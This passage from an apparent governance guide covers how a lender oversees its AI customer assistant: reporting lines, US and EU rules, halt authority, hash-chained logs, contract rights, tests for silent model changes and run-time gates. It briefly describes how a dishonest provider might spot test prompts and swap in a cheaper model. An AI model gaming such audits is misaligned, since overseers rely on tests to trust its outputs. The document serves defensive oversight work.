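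The three lines can exist formally and still do little. The American Banker article on unanswered questions notes that Enron had a risk committee, Arthur Andersen had quality controls and WorldCom had internal audit. But WorldCom better illustrates why reporting lines matter. Its internal auditors uncovered the company's accounting fraud in 2002, after the chief financial officer had asked them to postpone their work. They took their findings to the board's audit committee, which he did not control.

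### How banks do it, and what changed in 2026

Banks have developed the second line furthest, calling it model risk management. They list the models behind decisions such as lending, rank them, and have people other than the developers validate the important ones, usually before first use. Validators examine a model's assumptions and compare its outputs with what later happened. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

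US regulators set out this practice in 2011 in a letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Fed issued as SR 26-2. They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
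|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Critical analysis by objective, informed parties; depends on incentives, competence and influence | Critical analysis by objective experts with the expertise, sufficient independence and standing to bring about change |
| Vendor models | Banks should validate their own use of them | Validation is an important element, by the bank or an outside party |
| Structure | Separate reporting lines can support independence, but actions and outcomes are the test of it | Quality depends on the rigour of the review, not on organisational structure |
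| Legal status | Guidance that examiners long treated as binding | Not enforceable; ignoring it brings no criticism in itself |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

The 2011 and 2026 definitions of effective challenge overlap, but the older one is more useful for designing a job. In 2011 the Federal Reserve put incentives first, and to judge those a bank has to look at how a reviewer earns a bonus and who decides on promotion. The 2026 definition instead has "sufficient independence", which a bank could confirm from an organisation chart. The regulators deal with misaligned incentives in a separate passage on roles.

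A separate department can do poor work, but how an organisation arranges the checking also affects its rigour, as the Gujarat experiment showed. The lender can seat its checkers beside the customer service team if that helps them understand the messages, as long as the customer service director does not decide the checkers' pay.

The regulators accept that a vendor may withhold its model's code, data or methods, but they still expect banks to understand the product, monitor it and compare its outputs with real outcomes. The lender can do much of this with its own drafts, and can secure some of the rest through its contract.

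The law firm Davis Polk calls the new legal status a deliberate break with the years when examiners treated SR 11-7 as if it had the force of law. Regulators can still act against illegal, unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. But Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, reports that a new rule from the OCC and the FDIC also sets a higher threshold for formal supervisory criticism. Pressure from examiners therefore gives a bank's managers less reason than before to build a strong checking function.

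#### Two readings of the footnote on generative AI

SR 26-2 does not cover the lender's assistant, because the regulators exclude generative and agentic AI in a footnote, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". If the lender were a large bank, the guidance would cover its statistical credit-scoring model but not the language model that explains the score to applicants.

Many commentators concluded that regulators were stepping back, but American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion article, disagrees. It attributes the exclusion to how fast the technology changes and argues that banks' existing duties still apply. The American Banker article on unanswered questions agrees that banks still have to answer for these systems, but argues that removing a framework without replacing it is dangerous.

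The footnote supports the view that duties remain, because the regulators add that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. But they do not say how much control is enough, so a bank that reads 400 drafts a month and one that reads 40 could both believe they had complied.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Nearly three months later, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, still described the request as planned. Examiners did not wait for the request and had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors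 published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

The OCC's November framework is the closest thing to a federal replacement, and it covers testing, internal audit and independent challenge. But Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no new expectations and that banks need not assess themselves against it. A bank can use it to anticipate an examiner's questions, but the bank still has to decide for itself how many drafts to read and who can turn the system off.

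### What EU law asks of deployers

The EU's AI Act is binding and places duties on deployers as well as producers of systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A deployer must follow the producer's instructions, monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

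The Act also requires a deployer to suspend use of the system and inform the producer and the authorities if the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Somebody in the organisation therefore needs the power to suspend it. For credit scoring, the deployer must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use.

The amendments of July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety laws. The lender's assistant is probably not high-risk, because it only writes about decisions made elsewhere. It would probably become high-risk if the lender let it recommend which applications to refuse, so this is one of the changes that its inventory entry should name.

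### Budget, reporting line and the power to stop

The checkers need a budget that the customer service department cannot take away. The organisation could protect it by tying it to the inventory, so that each new use that reaches customers adds money for its own checking. Otherwise the same few people have to cover more systems each year and can keep up only by reading less of each system's output. At the lender, the head of checking could report to the chief risk officer and have the right to speak to the board's risk committee without the chief executive present.

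Authority to stop a system is harder to establish, because a halt costs money at once and the harm it prevents may never become visible. The lender should settle the terms in writing before anyone needs them:

- The head of checking, or a named deputy, can halt the whole assistant or a single type of message without asking customer service.
- The mandate names some triggers in advance, such as a refusal letter that gives a false reason.
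- Only the chief executive can lift the halt against the checkers' advice, and must give written reasons to the risk committee.
- The halted messages stay off while the chief executive decides.

The authority to stop the assistant is of little use if the lender cannot manage without it. The assistant sends more than 3,000 messages a day, and nobody will want to halt it if customers would then get no answer. The lender therefore needs a fallback, perhaps fixed templates for reminders and a few trained staff for refusals, and should rehearse switching to it. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework similarly suggests that banks document and test how they would suspend their more consequential systems and keep essential services running.

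Checkers will also halt the assistant over trivial matters if their managers blame them for every fault they miss but never for a needless halt, and customers will then wait for answers they need. Recording each halt and later judging whether it was justified gives checkers a reason to avoid needless halts as well as missed faults. If checkers can halt one type of message instead of the whole assistant, a needless halt also affects fewer customers.

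### Staffing the function

Reading 400 drafts takes only about an eighth of one person's month. Most of the work is keeping the inventory, agreeing on what the rules mean, tracing faults and making sure someone fixes them. Much of this requires knowledge of the business, which affects the choice between employees and outsiders.

| Arrangement | Cost | Knowledge | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | High fixed cost; hard to justify for a few uses | Best on products, customers and rules | Free of the producer, but close to colleagues who want the system to run |
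| Team shared across a group of companies | Spread over several companies | Good on AI, weaker on each company's products | Further from each business unit, but still answers to the group's management |
| Outside contractor | Low to start; rises with each job | May know AI well, but has to learn the business | Depends on who hires it and whether it hopes for more work |

A contractor is not necessarily the most independent of the three. If the customer service director hires the firm, sets its scope and decides whether to renew its contract, the lender has recreated much of the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The risk function or the board should hold the contract. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies add that a bank using outside help should oversee the work and fit it into its own risk management. If a contractor reports that 12 of 400 drafts broke a rule, someone at the lender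 still has to get the assistant changed.

For the lender, the best choice seems to be a small in-house team in the risk function, with a contractor re-reading part of its sample. The team would know the lending rules, and the contractor would notice if the team had become lenient. A shared team makes more sense for a group whose companies use similar systems, as long as a small company's problems do not wait behind a large one's.

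A firm of 50 people cannot afford three lines, and most of its AI uses will not need them. Such a firm might use AI for six tasks, only one of which is writing to customers. The finance manager, whose pay does not depend on sales, could read 100 of the customer messages a month in about five hours, and the owner could give her written permission to switch the tool off. A contractor could re-read some of the same messages every quarter. This check is weaker than the lender's because the owner profits from the tool and can dismiss both the finance manager and the contractor. Several firms could strengthen it by jointly hiring one contractor, perhaps through a trade association, so that no single owner could end the contractor's work.

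Small firms can also borrow materials. Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks* describes a glossary from a partnership that the US Treasury formed with industry. The glossary is meant to help managers and examiners use terms consistently and to help banks question their suppliers. It may help the finance manager understand the supplier's answer when she asks what changed, though it won't find a faulty message.

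### How the function fails

Suppose the lender's checkers can advise but cannot stop a system. In March they report that some refusal letters give the wrong reason. Customer service agrees and schedules a correction for the next release, which slips to June. Everyone has followed the procedure, yet applicants have received false explanations for three months. The FAA's technical experts were in a similar position when their managers overruled them on the 737 MAX. Internal audit can look for this pattern by counting how long serious findings stay open and recording who allowed the system to run in the meantime. If the checkers have never halted a system, the systems may be excellent or the checkers may have no real power. Rehearsing a halt would help show which.

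Even with all the authority it needs, the function can also fail because of how its head is paid. If she earns a bonus for each AI project that launches on time, every halt reduces her pay. She can protect her bonus without falsifying anything, by choosing a smaller sample, counting doubtful drafts as acceptable or saving an awkward finding for the next quarter. The risk committee should set her pay without regard to launches. If it wants to reward performance, it can have someone else repeat her team's checks and base the reward on how accurate the team's verdicts were, as the Gujarat researchers did with their auditors.

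A team with power and sensible pay may still see only what other people send it. Customer service might submit 200 draft answers to ordinary questions from a test before launch, and the team might correctly find nothing wrong. The faults could be in the refusal letters, or in a new use that nobody reported. Checkers need to draw their own samples from everything the assistant produces and search for unlisted tools themselves. If every entry in the inventory came from the department that owns the system, the team probably hasn't done that search.

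## Getting the evidence: records, contract rights and detection of unannounced changes

Checkers can draw their own samples only if the organisation keeps a record of what its AI system did. If the producer holds the only copy of the assistant's messages, the lender has to ask the producer for the evidence it needs to judge the producer's model.

### What to record

An outsider can retrace what happened to a message only if the record contains the input, the output, any documents the system retrieved, any actions it took in other software, the model version and the settings. The record also needs each check's verdict and the version of the rule that the checker applied. This invented record covers one message from the lender's assistant.

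| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number and time | 41,207; 12 March 2026, 10:42 |
| Use | Repayment questions |
| Input | "What would I pay each month if I took five years?" |
| Instructions to the model | Version 14, full text stored |
| Retrieved documents | Loan offer; rate sheet, version 8 |
| Tool actions | Repayment calculator: $8,000, 60 months, 7.9% a year; result $161.83 |
| Model requested, and model named in the response | Dated version of 15 January 2026 in both |
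| Host and settings | Producer's own service; randomness, length limit and reasoning level |
| Output | "Your monthly payment would be $161.83." |
| Verdict, added on 13 March as record 44,310 | Broke the interest-rate rule, version 3; staff reader 2 |

The assistant had the interest rate and left it out, so the lender should look at its instructions to the model. If the rate sheet had been missing, the output would have looked the same, but the lender would have had to repair the document search instead.

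If the name of the model that answered a request is not stored, it can be hard to establish later. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) asked language models whether to fund start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the test a year later. The first round had not stored the name of the model that answered each request. For three of the four models, old bills roughly confirmed which one had answered. OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough for the fourth, so the only evidence left was the program that had sent the requests. Facchini had saved every prompt, and could show that the wording was identical in both years.

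The settings can affect results as much as the model does. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) reports that results under one model name shifted within a single day between configurations that differed in six components, and the study could not identify which component caused the shift. Without a record of the settings, the lender could easily blame the producer for a change its own engineers had made.

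### How a log can expose later alteration

An append-only log accepts new entries but no edits or deletions, which is why the verdict above has its own record. An administrator with enough access may still be able to edit or delete entries, but a hash chain makes such tampering visible. The chain relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one.

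1. The logging program writes the first record and computes its fingerprint.
2. For each later record, it computes a fingerprint of the new text together with the previous record's fingerprint: fingerprint of record n = hash(text of record n + fingerprint of record n − 1).
3. Every night, it sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside the lender, such as an audit firm or a timestamping service, who stores it with the date.
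4. To check the log, an auditor recomputes every fingerprint from the first record onwards and compares the results with the stored fingerprints and the outside copies.

Suppose that, after a complaint, an employee adds the missing interest rate to record 41,207. The record no longer matches its fingerprint. The employee can replace the fingerprint, but then record 41,208 fails the check, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controlled the whole log could recompute every fingerprint, but the result would not match the fingerprint that the outside party received on the night of 12 March.

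XSOC Corp recommends logs of this kind in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. According to XSOC, signing the records of a system that produces 1,000 outputs a second takes about 1.4% of one processor core. XSOC sells security technology, so it has reason to understate the processing power needed. But the lender's assistant sends only about one message every 26 seconds, so processing power is unlikely to be an obstacle.

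A hash chain cannot reveal a record that nobody wrote. If the logging program fails for an hour, or an engineer routes refusal letters around it, the remaining records still form a valid chain. The chain also cannot show that a record was true when it was written. An insider can still rewrite any record added since the last outside copy.

To find missing records, the lender has to compare the log with a count from another source. If its email service delivered 100,000 of the assistant's messages in March and the log contains 99,200, 800 records are missing. The lender can also compare the log with the number of requests on the producer's bill.

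### Customers' privacy

Borrowers tell their lender about debts, illnesses and divorces, and a complete log keeps all of it. The lender could store the full text of only a random sample of messages, but then it could not investigate complaints about the rest. A better compromise is to keep the technical entries and verdicts for years and delete the text after, say, six months, unless a complaint is open. The lender would still know its past violation rates but could no longer grade the deleted messages against a new rule.

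Replacing names and account numbers with codes helps protect borrowers' privacy, but a borrower who describes an accident at a named factory may still be recognisable. Codes can also hide violations, because a checker who cannot see names will not notice that the assistant sent one borrower's balance to another. Some checkers therefore need the original text, and the lender should log each time someone opens it.

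Removing a customer's record from an append-only log breaks the chain, but encryption lets the lender make the record unreadable without removing it. XSOC recommends a separate key for each record, so that a thief with one key can read only one record. If the chain's fingerprints are computed from the encrypted text, the lender can also destroy a record's key when the customer has a right to erasure, and the fingerprint will still match. The lender should not store fingerprints of the unencrypted text, because someone could guess a short message and check whether its fingerprint matches.

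### What to ask for in the contract

The lender's own records cover its side of the arrangement. For the rest, it needs rights against the producer:

- The producer keeps a fixed version of the model available until an agreed date and does not redirect its name to another model.
- The producer gives notice of changes to safety filters, routing and default settings as well as to the model itself.
- The lender may test the model, let an outside auditor do so and publish the results.
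- The producer reports incidents that may have affected the lender's outputs, with the dates and the versions involved.
- The lender can export any logs that the producer keeps about its requests.

The first of these matters because a model name is often an alias, a label the provider can move from one version to the next. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents of nine AI providers and found that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in 19 months. All nine providers also offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which version each alias currently stands for.

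A model's behaviour can change even when its version is fixed. Anthropic keeps the weights unchanged for each model name but warns that it may change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them, which can alter behaviour slightly. Behaviour can also differ between hosts. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure service turns on content filters by default that OpenAI's own service lacks.

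A duty to report incidents would help the lender find messages affected by a temporary fault. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. A customer who learned the dates could recheck the messages from those weeks.

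#### What the providers' terms offer

Facchini reviewed six companies' public documents in October 2026. The notice periods below come from that review, OpenAI's documentation and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Company | Stated minimum notice before retirement | A recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; possibly 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 3 months, ending 14 January 2027 |
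| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days, ending 30 November 2026 |
| Google | None for stable versions; 2 weeks for previews | Redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash from 8 October 2026 |
| Mistral | 6 months for generally available models | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months, ending 31 May 2026 |
| Together AI, which hosts other companies' models | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | Removed DeepSeek V3.1 from its shared service on 14 May 2026 |

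OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice stated in their own policies. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no stated reason in this case. A customer who reaches a model through another company's cloud also has to check that company's retirement dates. Microsoft's *Model retirements* sets retirement at 18 months after launch but allows Microsoft to retire a model sooner over security or compliance problems.

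None of the contracts Facchini read required the provider to keep a particular model stable or to announce changes. The notice periods appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time. Large customers may negotiate better terms privately. The lender should at least try to have the notice period written into its contract. Sixty days is probably enough to test a replacement and correct the assistant's instructions, but two weeks is not.

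Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms that restrict or might restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms forbid it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them, which might cover benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, and press reports named benchmarking among the concerns. A lender that grades its own assistant's messages is hardly competing with its supplier. Publishing a comparison of two suppliers is riskier, so the lender should get written permission first.

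A contractual right to audit may also be narrower than it sounds. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* lets customers audit how OpenAI handles their data, at most once a year, and makes the results OpenAI's confidential information. Such an audit would not help the lender find out how OpenAI tested a new model.

A small company will rarely get a big producer to change its standard terms. It can still choose between producers on these points, or run an open-weight model on computers it controls. Running its own copy removes the risk of unannounced changes, but the company then has to maintain it.

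### What a customer can verify

The lender can verify how the model behaves on the lender's own inputs by counting broken rules, comparing this month's answers with last month's and repeating requests that went wrong. It cannot see the weights or the training data, or confirm that the producer ran the internal tests it describes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access and sets out deeper levels that professional evaluators can negotiate.

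A customer cannot confirm that it is using the model the producer tested. The model name in a response is only the provider's own statement. Seven of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample publish quantitative safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering a request is the one those results describe.

This is not technically necessary. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each deployed version with a hash of its contents, so an evaluator who notes the hash can later request exactly the same version. The evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the version that the label describes.

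### Testing for unannounced changes

Facchini's study provides some evidence that even a dated version can change. It sent the same 5,400 requests to one dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again in September 2026. The model's preference for founders from elite universities shrank by about a fifth. A joint test of nine such effects found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test on its own. Another run five weeks later gave almost the same preference as the second. The results cannot show whether OpenAI had changed the model or only the systems around it.

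Changes can be larger under an alias, a name that the provider can point at newer versions of a model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 under an alias twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

#### A private set of prompts

The lender can look for such changes by rerunning a fixed set of prompts on a schedule:

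1. Staff write prompts that cover each of the assistant's uses, with invented customers so that no real data leaves the lender again. They keep the set private, so that the producer cannot tune its model to it.
2. They run the whole set twice on the same day to see how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.
3. They repeat the run every month, and after any announced change, with the same instructions, documents and settings.
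4. Checkers grade the old and new answers in a random order, without knowing which are which, so that a change in their own strictness cannot distort the comparison.

Test prompts should also look like ordinary traffic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the genuine model while giving customers a cheaper one.

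The double run matters because language models often give different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version disagreed with itself in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. Without the double run as a baseline, the lender might mistake ordinary variation for an update.

The lender should store the prompts and answers on its own systems. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its own tool for running such tests, so a customer who kept its tests only there would have had to move them.

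#### How many prompts a run needs

Suppose an update doubles the assistant's violation rate from 3% to 6%. The lender wants an 80% chance of noticing (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of prompts in each run:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.06 − 0.03)² ≈ 745

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The rest of the numerator measures how much the two rates vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the lender wants to detect. A more exact version of the formula gives 749, so about 750 prompts are enough. With 400 prompts, the lender would miss the doubling almost half the time. Detecting a rise from 3% to 4% would take about 5,300.

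The 750 prompts have to be independent. Asking 75 questions ten times each produces 750 answers but gives little evidence of how the system handles the thousands of other questions that customers ask. At three minutes an answer, grading one run takes a person about 38 hours. A simple program could check some rules, such as whether a message includes an interest rate, and staff could check the rest.

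The formula treats the two runs as separate samples. Because the prompts are the same, the lender can run a more sensitive test by looking only at those whose verdict changed. Suppose 15 prompts break a rule in both runs, eight only in the first and 30 only in the second. The totals are 23 and 45, or about 3% and 6%. If the model had not changed, the 38 changed verdicts should split roughly evenly, and a split as uneven as eight to 30 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries.

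If the lender runs a comparison every week at the 5% level, it will get two or three false alarms a year. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) offers a method for continuous testing. A program starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and goes through the prompts one at a time, betting on how the scores of the old and new answers will differ. If nothing has changed, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the lender can check the stake after every prompt and raise the alarm if it reaches 20.

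A single total can hide a change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a model's bias halved while a related component stayed the same, even though the model's version was fixed. Facchini found that one DeepSeek model favoured founders from elite universities by giving them much more money when it funded them, whereas its successor favoured them mainly by funding them more often. The lender should therefore also compare results for each rule and each use, although smaller groups of prompts can reveal only large changes.

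For a few sensitive questions, it can help to repeat one prompt many times. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) groups the answers by meaning and compares how often each occurs. Suppose the lender asks the assistant 100 times to explain the same refusal. In March, 90 answers blame low income and ten blame a short credit history. In April, the figures are 70 and 20, and the other ten answers give a reason not in the file. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the two months' proportions: ½ × (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20. The distance measures how much the answers changed but not whether they got worse, and here the ten invented reasons matter more than the distance.

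#### Cheaper alarms

Chauvin and colleagues developed a test for model changes that is cheap enough to run every hour. It sets the temperature, which controls how much chance affects each word, to zero. The model should then always output the highest-scoring word, but for some very short prompts two words are practically tied and the answer varies. A tiny change to the model can break the tie. The researchers find five such prompts, record 50 answers to each and later compare three new answers with them.

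On nine small models the researchers had deliberately altered, the test scored 0.9 for telling changed models from unchanged ones, where 0.5 is chance. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The next-best method that uses only the outputs scored 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI had redirected a Mistral model's name to a different model.

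The test requires the tester to set the temperature, and Anthropic removed that setting from the October 2026 version of its interface. The very short prompts are also easy to recognise, so the method works better for checking a producer that makes changes without announcing them than for checking one that is trying to cheat.

A cheating provider might send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely each answer from the service would be if that model had written it. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the test corrects for a general shift and then counts the answers that remain very unlikely.

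When a provider was replacing 10% of answers, the test detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of tests on each of 26 honest services. In the other three settings, the substitute was an older release of the same model, and in one of them the test never detected it. The test also needs the advertised model's weights, so the lender could not use it on a model whose producer keeps them private.

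A reseller can pass an identity check, which confirms that the right model is answering, and still give worse answers, for example by cutting off long inputs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 endpoints (individual model connections) from three unofficial resellers of well-known models and rated only four as low-risk. It also found that price did not predict accuracy.

The lender could run a cheap test every day, where the model allows it, and run the 750 prompts monthly and after each alarm. The cheap test can detect a change, but the lender needs the graded answers to tell whether more messages now break the rules. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) distinguishes detecting drift from governing it, so the lender has to decide in advance what it will do after a bad result. If the new answers break more rules, the head of checking can halt the affected messages, and the lender can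 return to the earlier version if its contract keeps that version available.

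## Writing rules that can be checked and enforcing them at run time

Returning to an earlier version of the model would undo a bad update, but it would not stop the 3,000 faulty drafts a month that the assistant was already writing before any update. The lender needs a gate to stop those drafts before customers read them. A gate can apply only rules that leave little room for interpretation, and most company policies are not written that precisely.

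### From a policy to a constraint

The lender's policy includes the sentence "Do not mislead customers about fees." Before a gate can apply it, the lender has to work out which messages it wants to prevent. Its staff collect complaints and drafts that they consider misleading, and find three common problems:

- Some drafts quote a late fee of $20 when the price table says $25.
- Some tell applicants that they are sure to get a loan. The lender charges $50 to process an application, so people who believe this may pay the fee and then get a refusal.
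- Some quote the late fee to borrowers who have just lost their jobs. The lender often waives the fee in such cases, so even the correct amount gives the wrong impression.

Staff then write a test for each problem.

| Constraint | Breaks it | Does not break it | Checker | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fee in a draft matches the price table in force that day | "The late fee is $20." | "The late fee is $25." | Program | The assistant writes a new draft |
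| No draft says or implies that the lender will approve an application | "You'll have no trouble getting this loan." | "We will decide within two days." | Classifier or LLM judge | A member of staff reads the draft |
| A person answers any customer who mentions job loss, illness, bereavement or being unable to pay | An automatic reply to "I lost my job. What's the late fee?" | An automatic reply to "What's the late fee?" | Classifier, then a person | The hardship team replies |

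Even the fee test takes some thought to design, because a program cannot easily determine whether "$25" is a fee, an instalment or part of a balance. The lender can make the test easier by having the assistant write a code such as LATE_FEE in the draft, which a program then replaces with the amount from the price table. If any other sum of money does not match the customer's loan record or the repayment calculator, the program holds the draft.

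The approval test depends on the meaning of the words, so the lender should find out whether people can apply it before asking software to. For the data behind *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a filter for compliance violations, two annotators labelled every prompt separately and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The annotators' agreement was 0.91, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If two of the lender's staff grade the same 100 drafts and often disagree about what "implies" approval, the constraint needs more examples.

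A constraint should also specify what happens next. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, a proposal from the company SuperAgentX AI, write this as:

Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ)

Here q is the request, Π is the set of policies, d is the decision and Γ is the list of obligations that come with it. When a borrower mentions losing a job, the decision is to send no automatic reply. The obligations could be to pass the message to the hardship team within one working day and to record which rule applied. In *Biosecure-LLM Framework*, Palmer, Potter and colleagues also want the log to name the specific rule behind every block. They argue that refusals by general-purpose filters usually cannot be traced to a specific rule.

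The three tests do not cover everything the policy sentence covers. A draft can quote the late fee correctly, promise nothing and still leave out the $50 processing fee. The lender should therefore keep the original sentence as the standard for staff who read samples of drafts. When they find a misleading message that passed every test, they can write a new constraint.

### What each kind of check can decide

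A program applies fixed instructions, while a classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories. The costs below are rough illustrations that assume a staff member costs $30 an hour and takes three minutes per draft, and an LLM judge costs 0.3 cents per draft.

| Check | What it can decide | Cost for 100,000 drafts | Delay per draft | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Whether an amount, date or required phrase matches a record | Almost nothing once written | Milliseconds | Misses unexpected wording; flags harmless text that fits a pattern |
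| Classifier | Whether a text belongs to a category with many graded examples | About two hours of computing | 30 to 70 milliseconds | Misses violations unlike its examples |
| LLM judge | Whether a draft breaks a rule written in ordinary language | $300 | Often a second or more | Misreads the rule; gives different verdicts on the same draft |
| Person | Most things, including cases that no rule foresaw | $150,000 | Minutes to days | Overlooks faults when tired or rushed; approves out of habit |

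The figure for the classifier's delay comes from *RealGuard* (2026), in which small models took 29 to 68 milliseconds to classify an input and another 218 to 245 milliseconds to write an explanation. A customer would hardly notice the extra quarter of a second, so the lender has little reason to drop explanations to save time.

Programs check exact rules reliably, but they do badly with rules about meaning. *StepShield* (2026) compared ways of detecting AI agents that had gone off course. A check using fixed patterns flagged 86% of the bad cases, but also 78% of the acceptable ones. An LLM judge flagged 95.4% of the bad cases and 5.6% of the acceptable ones. The lender would probably see a similar difference between an LLM judge and a search for the word "approved" if it used them to detect promises of approval, because the word also appears in many harmless sentences.

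Human reviewers can handle the widest range of cases but cost far more than automatic checks. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) notes that companies will soon run thousands of agents and that human approval isn't always the recommended safeguard. The lender should save its staff's time for hardship cases and drafts that the automatic checks flag.

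It makes sense to run the cheap checks first. *COGNIT-Guard* describes a two-stage system that took about 42 milliseconds per item and classified 129 of 130 items correctly. A sample of 130 is too small to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 3%, but the design suits the lender because the program can reject a wrong fee before the lender pays for an LLM judge to read the rest of the draft.

### Where the gate sits

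An input gate checks the customer's message before the model sees it. The hardship test belongs here because it depends on what the customer wrote and because the lender has no use for a draft it will not send. An input gate cannot detect a wrong fee, since the assistant has not quoted one yet.

The fee and approval tests therefore have to run on the finished draft. This is easy with email. In a live chat, the customer may see each word as the model produces it and could read a promise before the gate blocks it. The lender would have to hold each answer until the checks finish.

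A third place for a gate is between the assistant and any software it can act in. Suppose the lender lets the assistant waive late fees. The gate should check the command sent to the billing system, such as "waive $25 on this loan", rather than the assistant's description of it. A program could allow one waiver of up to $25 per customer per year and send all other requests to a person. Palmer and colleagues similarly separate text from executable commands, and would have a person review a command before it runs.

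The billing system should accept waivers only through the gate. Orchid Security, which sells identity-management software, warned in an article in The Hacker News that a central gateway gives false comfort if some traffic bypasses it. The lender already uses the email service's count to find missing records, and that count would also reveal messages that bypassed the gate.

A checker's error rate can depend on where in the system it runs. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested filters on AI systems that control robots. One of them, Llama Guard, raised false alarms on 2.68% of safe tasks when it checked the input, but on 18.39% when it checked the robot's plan. The lender should therefore measure each check where it will run.

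### How many of the blocked messages are bad

Suppose the lender's checks together have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Of the 100,000 drafts, 3,000 break a rule and 97,000 are acceptable.

- The gate stops 0.90 × 3,000 = 2,700 violations and lets 300 through.
- It also stops 0.05 × 97,000 = 4,850 acceptable messages.
- It blocks 7,550 messages altogether, of which 2,700 / 7,550 = 36% were bad.

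The gate reduces the violation rate from 3% of all drafts to about 0.3% of the messages it passes. But it blocks 7.55% of drafts, more than twice the true violation rate, and nearly two thirds of those were fine. Acceptable drafts outnumber violations by 32 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more blocked messages than a high detection rate among the violations.

The share of blocked messages that are bad depends on three numbers:

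share bad = (sensitivity × violation rate) / (sensitivity × violation rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − violation rate))

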